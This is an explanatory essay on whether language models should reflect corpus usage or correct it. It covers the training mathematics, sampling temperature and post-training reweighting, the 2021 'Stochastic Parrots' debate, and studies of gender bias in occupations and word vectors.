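# Should language models reproduce language as people use it, or as it ought to be used?

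## What it means for a model to describe usage

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each word is to come next, given the words before it, and writes by using those estimates to pick words. Developers train it on a corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. The corpus contains careful prose, but also slurs, stereotypes, terms that have since become outdated, and dialects that many readers look down on.

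Researchers disagree about what should happen to the usage a model inherits. Some want the model to represent that usage as it stands, often because they use the model to study a language or a society. Others want developers to correct it towards usage they can defend. The disagreement involves two measures. Descriptive accuracy is how closely a model matches the way a stated group of people, or a stated body of text, uses language. Normative correctness is how closely a model's language matches a stated standard for how language ought to be used. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, and measuring either requires first specifying the group, text or standard.

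### Describing, prescribing and labelling

Linguists distinguished description from prescription long before language models existed. A descriptive grammar sets out the patterns that speakers follow, while a prescriptive one tells them which patterns they should follow. Outsiders often mistake description for permissiveness, a reading that the grammarian Pullum (2018) rejects in *The Perennial Difficulty of Defining What 'Descriptive' Means in Grammar*. Describing a dialect's rule does not mean recommending it, but a descriptive grammar still separates sentences that belong to a language from those that don't, and speakers still make slips.

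Pullum reports that a colleague remains unconvinced. The colleague argues that the name "standard English" implies a standard to meet, and that a rule putting *-s* on third-person verbs implies that millions of speakers who never use it are wrong. Pullum replies that the name doesn't matter, and that nobody could say how dialects differ without a description of each one. This seems right about the logic of a rule, but it doesn't address which dialect gets a detailed reference grammar. That choice can involve a value judgement even if every sentence in the grammar is true.

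Another essay in The Chronicle of Higher Education proposes testing descriptive work by checking whether sentences that a grammar allows, but that nobody has yet recorded, later turn up in what people say and write. Developers test language models in much the same way, by scoring their predictions on text that was not in the training corpus.

A dictionary editor can record an offensive word and attach a label to it, instead of repeating it without comment or replacing it with a better one. Grammars rarely need this option. Oxford Languages, the dictionary business of Oxford University Press, says its dictionaries "reflect, rather than dictate" usage, and compares them to a map rather than a set of directions. Its editors keep offensive words that are widely used because, as its *Sensitivity Labelling* explains, a reader who cannot look a word up may never learn that it is offensive.

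A word's label is part of its description, because how hearers take a word is a fact about its use. Oxford Languages' *Labelling our datasets* uses "derogatory" for words that people use to insult, and "offensive" for words likely to give offence whether or not the speaker intends it. It uses "non-standard" for common words that some people feel are bad English, which records their attitude without endorsing it.

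Labelling still takes judgement, including about whether an accurate definition helps readers. After complaints from Brazil about two entries that Oxford supplies to Google's dictionary, the editors rewrote *patroa* (the feminine of "boss") because the definition no longer matched how Brazilians use the word. They also took *mulher-solteira* ("single woman") off display because they considered the definition misleading and unhelpful, even though their research found it still accurate for some regional usage.

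Dictionary labels also change over time. In *"Often Contemptuous" and "Usually Offensive"*, Mother Jones (2013) reports that Merriam-Webster's Collegiate added the label "often contemptuous" to "redskin", a term for Native Americans, in its 1898 edition and dropped it in its 1910 edition. By 2009, the publisher's dictionary for learners carried a note advising that the word "should be avoided", according to Defector's *The Annotated History of a Slur*. The slang lexicographer Green, in *A Word's Gotta Do*, calls the dictionary-maker "a witness, not a judge", but concedes that witnesses take sides too.

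### Why next-word training is descriptive

A language model's training objective is descriptive. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Resnik (2024) defines a language as a probability distribution over strings of words, and a language model as another distribution built to approximate it. By this definition, a good model is one that approximates the language closely.

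The mathematics is short. Let p(w) be the share of cases in which word w comes next in the corpus after a given stretch of text, and let q(w) be the probability the model gives to w. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln q(w) over the words that did come next:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(w) ln p(w) splits the loss into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

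H(p), the entropy of the corpus, measures how unpredictable the next word is for any predictor, and training cannot change it. D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)) is the divergence between corpus and model. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

Take an invented example, built on a word that Resnik also uses. In some corpus, sentences that begin with a nurse continue with "she" 90% of the time and with "he" 10% of the time. (Real sentences offer more choices, but two will do.) The entropy is then about 0.325 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Four models that split the pronouns differently would have these losses:

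| Model's split, she/he | Cross-entropy loss | Excess over the corpus's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 98.8/1.2 | 0.452 | 0.127 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 100/0 | infinite | infinite |

A model's loss rises if it exaggerates the pattern or evens it out. The loss is highest for a model that never predicts "he", because it assigns zero probability to every "he" in the corpus.

The formula does not take into account whether a pattern is fair, or even whether it is correct English. A model that matches its corpus gives typing errors a probability in proportion to their frequency, although a grammarian would disregard them. Resnik objects to this lack of distinction. In text, "nurse" often appears near both "hospital" and "she". The link to "hospital" comes from what the word means, and the link to "she" from how a society has distributed jobs, but learning either link lowers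 the loss in the same way. Resnik concludes that harmful bias is part of what a language model is. That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports, because the mathematics describes the target of training and leaves open what a model represents internally. Resnik grants that there is no proof that models fail to encode the difference between the two kinds of link, but puts the burden of proof on those who think they do encode it.

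### Whose usage

A model that describes usage must match the usage in some body of texts. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues argue in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (2025) that every language model is a model of some variety of a language, whether or not its developers know which. They define a variety as a population of texts identified by facts outside the texts themselves: who produced them (dialect), in what setting (register) and when (period). Twentieth-century Scottish novels by women form a variety, and so does English as a whole. A corpus is a sample from such a population, though it may be a poor one, as a handful of British emails and conversations would be for British English.

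In the nurse example, suppose half of the relevant sentences come from mid-century novels, where the split is 98/2, and half from recent hospital newsletters, where it is 82/18. The overall split is then 90/10, and a model can match it perfectly without describing the usage of either the novelists or the newsletter writers. More context may help, since a prompt in the style of an old novel can shift the model's estimates towards 98/2. Without such a clue, its estimates depend on how much of each kind of text the developers happened to collect.

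Representation bias is error that arises when a corpus over- or under-samples some speakers. Grieve and colleagues give the example of a corpus meant to cover American English but drawn mostly from highly educated, middle-class white writers in big coastal cities. They recommend better sampling, though whether web text can represent speakers at all was already disputed in 2021. They also concede that a socially balanced corpus of English would still lead a model to produce racist text, because some English text is racist. This is historical bias, meaning objectionable patterns that remain even when the sampling is perfect.

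Grieve and colleagues suggest addressing that problem by giving extra weight in training to groups that society has disadvantaged, or whose outlook it wishes to encourage. This may be a good idea, but it is a correction, because once developers weight the corpus by merit, the model describes a population of texts that they have designed.

### From probabilities to text

Even a perfectly accurate model needs a rule for choosing words from its probabilities, and that rule can make the output inaccurate. The usual control is temperature, a number T that the user or developer sets. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

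At T = 1 the probabilities stay at 90% for "she" and 10% for "he", so in a thousand stories about nurses, about 900 would use "she" and 100 would use "he". At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, giving 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to about 98.8% and 1.2%. About 12 of the thousand stories would then use "he". At T = 0, which by convention means the program always takes the most likely word, none would.

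This is bias amplification, in which a model produces a pattern more often than it occurs in the corpus. The model's estimates in the example are exactly right, so a critic who counts pronouns in the output and a defender who checks the model's probabilities could both report truthfully and still disagree about whether the model is accurate. Raising the temperature is a clumsy fix because it also flattens the probabilities for every other word in the story. At T = 2 the split softens to 75/25, and an even split would require a temperature at which all words are equally likely.

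### Post-training as reweighting

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next word. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, which shifts a base model towards preferred answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that gives each answer a score r. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which *FestDPO* (2026) sets out. In this model, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, A's minus B's, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−difference)).

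Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Resnik explains why the penalty is there: without it, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. A number β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution to this trade-off by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, which makes the logarithm of the new probability equal to the logarithm of the old one, plus r/β, plus a constant. In other words:

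new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Post-training of this kind therefore reweights the base model's usage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. As β shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. The formula describes the intended result, which real training only approximates.

For the nurse, the odds of "she" to "he" start at nine to one. To make them even, the reward for "he" must exceed the reward for "she" by an amount d that satisfies 9 × exp(−d/β) = 1, so d = β ln 9, or about 2.2β. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the general method, which is to reward outputs the base model underweights relative to a chosen target and penalize those it overweights. Here that means rewards of about +1.61β for "he" and −0.59β for "she".

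An even split is hard to reach by collecting raters' preferences. If raters do not care which pronoun a story uses, the two rewards are equal and the split between "she" and "he" stays at 90/10. With β at 0.1, an even split requires raters to prefer the "he" version about 55.5% of the time. If they prefer the "she" version 55% of the time, the model ends at about 98.5/1.5. If they prefer "he" 90% of the time, perhaps because they want to correct the stereotype, "she" almost disappears. Raters judge answers one pair at a time, but a 50/50 split is a property of many answers together, so someone has to choose that target and build the reward to fit it.

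The pressure towards a single answer is more general. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, and the penalty only works against it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the narrowing in OLMo-2, an open model available at each stage of its training. They asked it to choose among options in stated proportions and computed the distance between those proportions and its actual choices, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (a complete mismatch). The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

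Training on reward cannot be the whole cause, since the gap grew in the first of those stages, and Jang and colleagues found a similar gap in a Mistral model whose developers say they post-trained it only on example answers. The base models were not good samplers to begin with. But more training does not by itself seem to make sampling worse, since a Qwen model trained further on trillions of words and code, without instructions, sampled about as well as its base model.

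Post-training can also change whose usage a model reflects. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (Nissim, 2026) describes how Camoscio, one of several "Italian" models, was made. Its developers started with one of Meta's LLaMA models, which had learned mainly from English; for LLaMA 2, Meta put the Italian share of the training text at 0.11%. They then tuned the model on about 52,000 instructions and answers. A language model had generated these in English from 175 human examples, and another model had translated them into Italian. Nissim calls the product of such methods "nobody's language".

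Nissim does not want developers to repair this in every case, and tentatively proposes building two kinds of model: research models trained on unaltered text, for studying how people use language, and products designed to write in recognisably artificial language. On this view, the choice between describing usage and correcting it depends on what a model is for.

### Recognising, reporting and writing

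What it means for a model to describe usage also depends on which of its abilities is at issue. Recognition is the ability to identify and interpret a usage, whether or not the model produces it. In the nurse example, this means reading "the nurse took off his coat" and connecting "his" to the nurse. A report is the model's answer to a question about usage. A good report would be that "she" appears about nine times in ten in this corpus. Default output is what the model writes when nobody has asked for a particular style or wording, such as the pronoun it uses when a user asks for a story about a nurse and mentions no gender.

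A model can have one of these abilities without the other. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary for a behavioural science journal, notes that researchers can use a base model's probabilities to tell whether a sentence is grammatical, although base models appear unable to judge this explicitly when asked.

Post-trained models can report a distribution that their own writing doesn't follow. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two options in a 70/30 ratio, one choice per call. It chose the same option in all 200 calls. When they swapped the ratio, it switched to the other option, so the instruction was having an effect. When they asked for the whole distribution in one answer, the model gave 70/30, though this was an easier task because the prompt had stated the figures. Raising the temperature could not fix the sampling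 on some of their targets, because the model favored one option so strongly that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature near 17, and the software allowed at most 2.

An earlier experiment suggested that default answers lean towards an ideal. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, such as daily hours of television, then for the ideal amount, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 topics, the first number differed from GPT-4's average in the direction of its ideal. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because many of the first numbers were close to three whatever the topic, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. The ideal was often zero, so a habit of answering "three" would produce much of the same result.

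Resnik warns that what a model reports when asked directly may not reflect the associations it draws on when writing about something else, so a correct figure for nurses doesn't guarantee that the model's next story will be consistent with that figure.

Someone who wants description and someone who wants correction may be asking for compatible things. A dictionary editor can do both by including a slur, labelling how people take it, and keeping it out of the definitions of other words. A developer could likewise aim for a model that understands "his" in a sentence about a nurse, reports the corpus's 90/10 gender split for nurses when a historian asks, and writes equal numbers of male and female nurses in its own stories. The developer would still need to justify the even split, because the corpus doesn't provide a reason for it.

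## The 2021 dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

In January 2021, researchers began arguing publicly about whether people who want to correct a model's usage must tell readers that others would choose differently. The argument began over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They warned, among other things, that training corpora had grown too large for anyone to know what was in them. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that stitches words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Many people had heard of the paper before they could read it, because Gebru had left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over it.

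On January 23, 2021, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg posted *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, which endorses most of the paper but makes two objections. Goldberg argues that the authors blame the size of models for faults that small models share, and that they take a side on whether a model should describe usage or correct it without mentioning that there is another side. Critics and defenders have since disagreed about what the authors claimed.

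### Who is missing from web text

Bender and colleagues argue that a huge web corpus still isn't representative, because people drop out at every stage between writing and training. Internet users are younger than the population as a whole and more likely to live in developed countries. Developers also rely on particular sites. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an early model, from pages linked on Reddit, a discussion site where 67% of US users in 2016 were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys have found that 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors are women or girls. Harassment makes such sites less welcoming to some groups, and Twitter sometimes suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. Older people who write against ageism often prefer blogs, which a web crawler may miss because few other sites link to them.

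Developers then filter what they have collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Bender and colleagues note that nobody had measured what else this removed. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and a handful are racist. The list includes "twink", a slang term for a young gay man, so the filter also removes pages that gay people write for each other. Bender and colleagues warn that if developers filter out such writing, "we fail to provide training data that reclaims slurs".

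Later studies support the point about filters. Dodge and colleagues, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), traced the word list to a search engine, whose developers had wanted to keep offensive words out of its suggested searches. They also tested whether the filter was more likely to remove pages that mention minority identities, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of filters for collections of captioned images, reports that it was. The same study cites Gururangan and colleagues, who found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured writing from wealthier, urban and larger schools.

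Bender and colleagues also make the stronger claim that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the general population. This may be true, but their figures don't establish it. The figures show who uses Reddit and who edits Wikipedia, while testing the claim would require comparing the views in a corpus with those in a population. The evidence does support the weaker claim that web text comes from a skewed sample of speakers.

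### Value-lock

A corpus also stops at some date, while usage keeps changing. Social movements deliberately change it by introducing new words and new ways of describing events. Bender and colleagues use "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on a language model "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings", or fixes them in place.

"Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence. As it grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and wrote or updated articles about earlier shootings, which they now treated as connected. A model trained before this would have learned the older framing. A model trained afterwards might still miss the change, because the new articles are a small part of a large corpus and the press tends to ignore peaceful protests and little-known movements. The paper doubts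 that even large companies could afford to retrain models from scratch often enough to keep up. Further training of an existing model would be cheaper and might help, but someone would have to find texts that capture the change.

Someone who only wants accurate description can accept most of this. A model trained on text from 2019 describes the usage of 2019, and anyone who takes it for current usage is mistaken, whatever they think of the change. (A historian who trains a model only on old text wants this lock.) But the phrase "less-inclusive" adds a judgement. Usage can also become harsher, and a model with an old corpus would then preserve the kinder wording, so the age of a usage can't be the whole objection to it.

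### The harms, and Goldberg's objection

Goldberg mainly objects to section 6.2 of the paper, "Risks and Harms", in which Bender and colleagues describe a range of biased language. The mildest examples are phrases such as "women doctors", when it suggests that doctors are normally men, and "both genders", which leaves out people who are neither. Stronger examples are terms that people openly dispute, such as "illegal immigrants" as opposed to "undocumented immigrants", and the most extreme are slurs. Blocklists catch only some of this language because it can be biased without containing a banned word, as when someone calls a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum".

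"Stochastic Parrots" predicts that models that generate text will "reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input". Readers who belong to a stereotyped group may suffer psychological harm, other readers may absorb the stereotype and discriminate, and developers may train later models on the output. Openly abusive output carries more severe versions of the same risks. A model's associations can also do harm when nobody reads its output, for instance when the model is part of a system that sorts documents or expands search queries. The paper also lists risks that have little to do with describing or correcting usage, which are that extremists could mass-produce recruitment posts, fluent translations could hide errors, and users could extract personal data.

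Goldberg sees a choice between reflecting the data as it is and reflecting "the world as we believe it should be", and argues for the first. Slurs are part of language, so a model trained without them is not a model of language as people use it. Such a model would also be useless for detecting abuse, since it would miss toxic messages whose words were missing from its training data. Loaded phrases should be kept too, because they are needed by scholars who compare political speeches or study a society through the texts it left behind, and by anyone who wants realistic fiction. Charles Bukowski wrote misogynist stories and the Wu-Tang Clan use the n-word in their lyrics, and Goldberg asks why a model that imitates a genre should be unable to do the same.

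Goldberg accepts that such output is inappropriate in many settings, perhaps most, but would let whoever builds the application decide case by case. A restriction inside the model would apply everywhere. It would also require someone to decide which words and phrases are objectionable, and Goldberg thinks the answers in "Stochastic Parrots" reflect North American, left-leaning beliefs. Goldberg writes that, at the least, "Stochastic Parrots" should have acknowledged that "there could be two kinds of LMs", both valid.

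These arguments defend recognition, unaltered models for research, and offensive writing on request. None of them shows that a model's default output should match its corpus, and Goldberg doesn't claim that it should. Most of section 6.2, meanwhile, concerns text that reaches readers, so a model that understood slurs but didn't volunteer them would satisfy much of what both sides want. (How many slurs a model has to see before it can recognise them is a matter for experiments.)

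The two positions are harder to reconcile when a model sorts documents or job applications. A program that uses a model to write text can block an offensive sentence before a reader sees it, but a sorting system produces only a decision, and the damage comes from associations inside the model. If control is left to the program, its developer has to find out which associations are affecting the decisions, which may be possible but is much more work than filtering words.

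### What the authors ask for

Some commenters on Goldberg's post replied that it attacked a position nobody held. A user called deving09 wrote that the authors never suggest the fixes Goldberg argues against, and that some of their earlier work raises similar objections. Another commenter, DeNeutoy, pointed out how often section 6.2 uses "if", which would make it a list of warnings that certain harms could follow if a model produces text for people to interpret or outputs abuse.

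Goldberg had clarified the day after posting that he read the section as prescribing how models should behave. He wrote that other people might read it as advice to careful users, and would probably agree with all of his criticism except the charge of one-sidedness.

The text partly supports each side, but Goldberg misread it on whether a model should be aware of slurs. Goldberg writes that the paper's answer is "no it definitely should not", but Section 6.2 contains no such statement. The passage about "twink" suggests the opposite, since "Stochastic Parrots" objects there to a filter that removes slurs along with the communities that have reclaimed them.

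"Stochastic Parrots" does prescribe how to build a corpus. It recommends that developers set aside money for curating data (deciding deliberately what goes into a corpus) and documenting it, and that they collect only as much text as they can document. It also proposes seeking out communities that are underrepresented online, perhaps through oral histories, and choosing what to put in instead of removing the worst afterwards. It lists harms but gives few rules about what a model should write, though calling something a harm already assumes some standard.

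### Corpus, language and world

DeNeutoy agreed with Goldberg that a model of language use should reflect actual use, but asked whether a model trained on web text does that. In March 2021, a commenter called MadamePratolungo went further, arguing that Goldberg, in contrasting "the data as it is" with the world as it should be, had treated the part of the internet that developers can collect as if it were the world as it is.

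Goldberg answered on April 8 that the wording was deliberate. "Data" meant the data, and "the data is reflective of the data". Text from Reddit shows how people use language there, and the question is whether a model trained on it should reflect that usage or someone's idea of how people ought to speak. Goldberg said that historians and sociologists had expressed interest in models that keep all the biases of a body of text. Goldberg added that developers can intervene at points other than the language model where fairness matters.

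This is consistent with the January post, whose one-line summary also refers to language as it appears in a training corpus, but it narrows the claim. The same post says that a model should reflect "how the language is actually being used", and Reddit accounts for only a small part of that use. If the claim covers only the corpus, it justifies a model of Reddit for people who study Reddit, but not the use of that model as a general model of English.

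MadamePratolungo replied with the example of GPT-3, which linked Muslims with terrorism and violence although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent. An anthropologist of online prejudice might want that link, but the commenter asked what good reason there could be for giving it to everyone else. Goldberg did not answer in the thread. Sampling speakers better might not be enough to fix the problem, because news reports cover attacks and rarely cover ordinary days. Even a perfect sample of all English writing might mention Muslims near violence far too often. A model can match its corpus, a population's usage or the facts about the world, and matching one does not guarantee matching the others.

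In the April reply, Goldberg also conceded that a model "probably" does not accurately reflect the language of its training corpus, because models are likely to over-represent common events and under-represent rare ones. Goldberg called this a fault that researchers should fix. DeNeutoy had already raised it against the argument from fiction, arguing that a model might use offensive words as novelists do, but that nobody could yet show it wasn't using them more often than they appear in its corpus.

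*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) reports a direct test. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so the researchers created artificial languages in which they knew the probability of every sequence. They trained two kinds of neural network on samples from these languages, including transformers, the design behind GPT-3, and compared the networks' probability estimates with the true values. The networks underestimated the probability of genuine sequences, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of rare sequences that the researchers had garbled. This partly supports Goldberg's guess, although the underestimation was not limited to rare sequences, and results from artificial languages may not apply exactly to English.

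The distortion matters to both sides. If a small group's way of speaking is rare in a corpus, a model will probably represent it less accurately than everyone else's, even if the developers haven't deliberately changed anything. Someone who cares only about descriptive accuracy therefore has a reason to collect extra text from that group.

### What better sampling would settle

Separating representation bias from historical bias clarifies much of the dispute. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) begins with two imaginary engineers. One finds that a smile detector often misses women's smiles, adds more photographs of women, and sees the problem shrink. The other finds that a model rarely rates women as suitable job candidates and also adds more data on women, but nothing changes. The model had learned from people's ratings of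 the candidates, and the added ratings contained the same prejudice.

More data helped the first engineer because the fault was representation bias. Suresh and Guttag use company bosses as an example of historical bias, which more sampling can't remove. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, so an image search for "CEO" that matched this figure would show about one woman in twenty pictures. Google changed its results to show more women. Suresh and Guttag don't say what the right share is. They want a group including the people affected to judge the harm, and accept that the judgement may conflict with accurate data.

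An invented example shows how the two kinds of bias can combine in one phrase. Suppose men write "woman doctor" in 30% of their mentions of doctors who are women, and women do so in 20% of theirs. If women write 12% of a corpus, which is within the range of those surveys of Wikipedia's editors, and men and women mention such doctors equally often, the phrase appears in 28.8% of mentions (0.88 × 30 + 0.12 × 20). If women write half the corpus, it appears in 25%, so better sampling removes 3.8 percentage points. Even in a corpus written entirely by women, it would appear in 20%. To go lower, developers would have to choose texts for their content about doctors rather than by who wrote them.

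Better sampling can address several of the complaints by Bender and colleagues. Developers could collect more text by women and older people, stop using a crude blocklist, and add recent writing. Goldberg has no reason to oppose these changes when the aim is to describe a whole population, and calls the paper's section on training data important reading. Other complaints would remain. From a perfect survey, a developer could learn how many people say "illegal immigrants" and how many say "undocumented immigrants", but not which term a model should use by default.

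In another of Resnik's examples, nurses are likely to wear blue clothing at work and a dress to a formal occasion. Both statements are statistically true. It is fine to use the blue clothing to guess who is a nurse, but in many settings it is wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. No sample of text, however good, can be used to tell which inference is acceptable. Resnik quotes Blodgett and colleagues, who call analysing bias "an inherently normative process".

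In practice, it is hard to tell which kind of bias caused a pattern. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that representation bias can create correlations in a dataset that look very similar to those left by historical bias. In the invented example, the rates for men and women were known, but developers who work with web text mostly don't know who wrote it, so they can't say how much of a pattern would remain in a better sample. This is a good reason to document a corpus, even for people who don't want to change it.

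A corpus that people can document fully will be smaller, however, and a late commenter on Goldberg's post, romanwerpachowski, pointed out that small datasets leave out small groups. The German Credit Dataset, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, has 1,000 entries. About 60,000 Sorbs, members of a Slavic minority, live in Germany, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would contain fewer than one on average. Suresh and Guttag point out that even with a larger, perfectly proportional sample, a model will probably be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population. A corpus may need to overrepresent such a group for a model to describe its members as well as it describes others.

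### Declaring contested assumptions

Before Goldberg's post, Lissack (2021), a philosopher of science, had already accused the authors  of hiding their politics. *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* criticises a draft that was circulating in December 2020. Lissack argues that the draft passes off advocacy as research, and lists twelve presuppositions that it should have stated. One is that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst off. Another is that some experts are wise enough to curate text for everyone else. Lissack warns that curation can turn into censorship, for instance if a model trained on approved text came to monitor what scientists say to one another.

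Some items on the list don't match the published paper well. Lissack reads it as claiming that language use in general reflects white supremacist and misogynistic views, but "Stochastic Parrots" says that such views are overrepresented in training data. Lissack also suggests that presenting advocacy as research borders on fraud, which seems far too strong for a paper that states its recommendations in the abstract. The complaint about labelling has slightly more merit. In lecture slides about the paper's history, Bender (2022) calls it a "survey/position paper" with no new data analysis or experiments, and labelling it that way when it was published might have prevented part of the dispute.

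"Stochastic Parrots" is more open about politics than its critics allow. Section 4.3 discusses how the #MeToo movement changed ideas of acceptable sexual behaviour. It argues that building any definition of such a shifting subject into a product is "necessarily political", even if the decision is to keep things as they were, and that any definition will be "concordant with some views and discordant with others". The paper also criticises tests of bias that start from the categories of US law, because other societies discriminate along other lines. These passages come close to the acknowledgement that Goldberg says is missing.

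"Stochastic Parrots" doesn't give the opposing view, though. The same passage ends by saying that measurements of bias must always take account of "marginalized perspectives", without explaining what to do when marginalised people disagree with one another, or when a scholar wants the bias left alone. Goldberg was wrong to write that the paper never hints at a debate, but right that it leaves out the strongest reasons for a purely descriptive model.

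A commenter called jvasilakes objected to the demand itself, arguing that much research at the time assumed bigger models were better and nobody criticised it for leaving that unstated. Asking only dissenters to label their assumptions, on this view, makes them look less trustworthy than everyone else. MadamePratolungo argued similarly that Goldberg treated existing usage as neutral and any wish to change it as partisan. Goldberg had in fact called the whole question largely political, but had also called siding with the world as it should be "even more political" and the descriptive view "highly non-controversial".

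The objection is sound, but it is a reason to ask everyone to state their values. Preferring fidelity to a corpus is also a value, and someone who holds it can say so and specify which corpus and for what use. Bender and colleagues already recommend that a dataset's documentation indicate the "researchers' goals, values, and motivations" in assembling it. By that standard, both they and Goldberg could have set out their own in more detail.

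### Why someone always chooses

Later in 2021, the computational linguist Anna Rogers tried to settle whether developers should curate text at all by arguing, in *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021), that they already do. She argues that taking whatever text is easiest to collect is a choice about whose language a model will learn, because there is no "language in general" for it to learn instead. A reviewer had objected that training sets were so large that they were no longer samples. Rogers replied that nobody has recorded all speech and writing, or should, and that anything less is a sample.

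Rogers calls Goldberg's case for describing usage "completely valid". Linguists and social scientists should not manipulate a corpus that represents what they study, and those who study prejudice should keep the racist comments in. But they can only know that a corpus represents its subject if someone has examined its contents. Most developers are also building systems to perform specific tasks, and natural frequencies may not suit those tasks. If a developer trained a question-answering system on the questions people ask in daily life, most of the examples would be about the time and the weather.

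Goldberg had proposed dealing with offensive language at a later stage, for instance by teaching a model to recognise it and then filtering the output. Rogers considers it an empirical question whether this works better than choosing the training text, and developers could do both. Either way, they would need carefully chosen examples, if only to test the filter.

Rogers also addresses Goldberg's question of who decides. Neither linguistics nor social science offers a single correct answer, and values differ between places. Discrimination by skin tone is tied to race in the United States, but to ethnicity, caste and class in India. Rogers agrees that nobody should impose one set of values on everyone, and thinks this is most likely to happen when the makers of a widely used product don't disclose the choices behind it. Those choices also affect how people speak, because people learn language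 partly from what they read, and GPT-3 was already producing 4.5 billion words a day in 2021.

This shows that no corpus is neutral by default, but some choices are easier to check than others. Rogers's definition of curation makes this difference easy to overlook because it covers choosing texts by what they say, how they say it or who is speaking. If a developer selects speakers to match a stated population, others can check the result against a census, which they can't do if the developer selects texts for their opinions. Opinions about content can also influence what looks like a neutral decision about sampling, since, as Romanwerpachowski's comment suggests, people who think a site is worthless will also think that a small sample of it is enough.

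### What Bender and Goldberg said later

Goldberg (2023), in *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, makes much the same argument as before, that models contain stereotypes because they model human language and humans stereotype. In Goldberg's view, people should take care when applying the models, but the stereotypes don't make the models less valid or interesting for science. Goldberg remains suspicious of how well models handle rare events, and calls the dominance of English and US culture in their training a "huge issue".

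In the 2023 essay, Goldberg also distinguishes models trained only on naturally occurring text, such as the original GPT-3, from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on computer code and on examples of how an assistant should behave. He thought this additional training made ChatGPT very different from a traditional language model. The case for leaving usage alone therefore applies best to base models and to research models of the kind Nissim proposes.

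Bender restated the point about data in stronger terms in a lecture at the University of Washington, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026). She argued that people treat datasets as representative because they are large or because nobody has curated them, although somebody made decisions at every step, from where to collect text to how to label it. She urged scholars in the humanities to resist using AI in their teaching and research, which leaves little room for the digital humanities projects that Goldberg had in mind. On one slide, she warned that unless "we" actively curate "the datasets we want", the datasets will represent dehumanizing ideologies such as white supremacy. That is closer to the position Goldberg attributed to Bender and her co-authors in 2021 than most of what they had written then, and it leaves open who "we" are and what should happen when they want different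 things.

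## Occupations and gender: matching the text, the workforce or an ideal

Governments count how many women and men do each job, so anyone can compare what a model writes about nurses or engineers with the actual workforce. Few other kinds of usage allow such a check. Researchers began making these comparisons about five years before the "Stochastic Parrots" dispute, using word vectors, a simpler technology than today's language models.

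### Words as lists of numbers

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program sets the numbers by recording which words appear near which others in a corpus, so words that appear near similar words end up with similar lists. To compare two words, the program multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it first scales every vector to length one, the total is 1 for identical vectors, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

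Differences between vectors also carry information. To complete "man is to king as woman is to x", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and looks for the closest word, which is "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried such analogies on a popular set of vectors trained on Google News articles. When they replaced "king" with "computer programmer", the answer was "homemaker", although they had some reason to expect little gender bias because professional journalists wrote much of the text.

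One example could be a fluke, so they also had a program generate 150 pairs of words that differ roughly as "she" differs from "he", and showed each pair to ten US crowd workers. At least five workers rated 72 of the pairs as appropriate, including "queen" and "king", and at least five rated 29 as stereotyped, including "nurse" and "surgeon".

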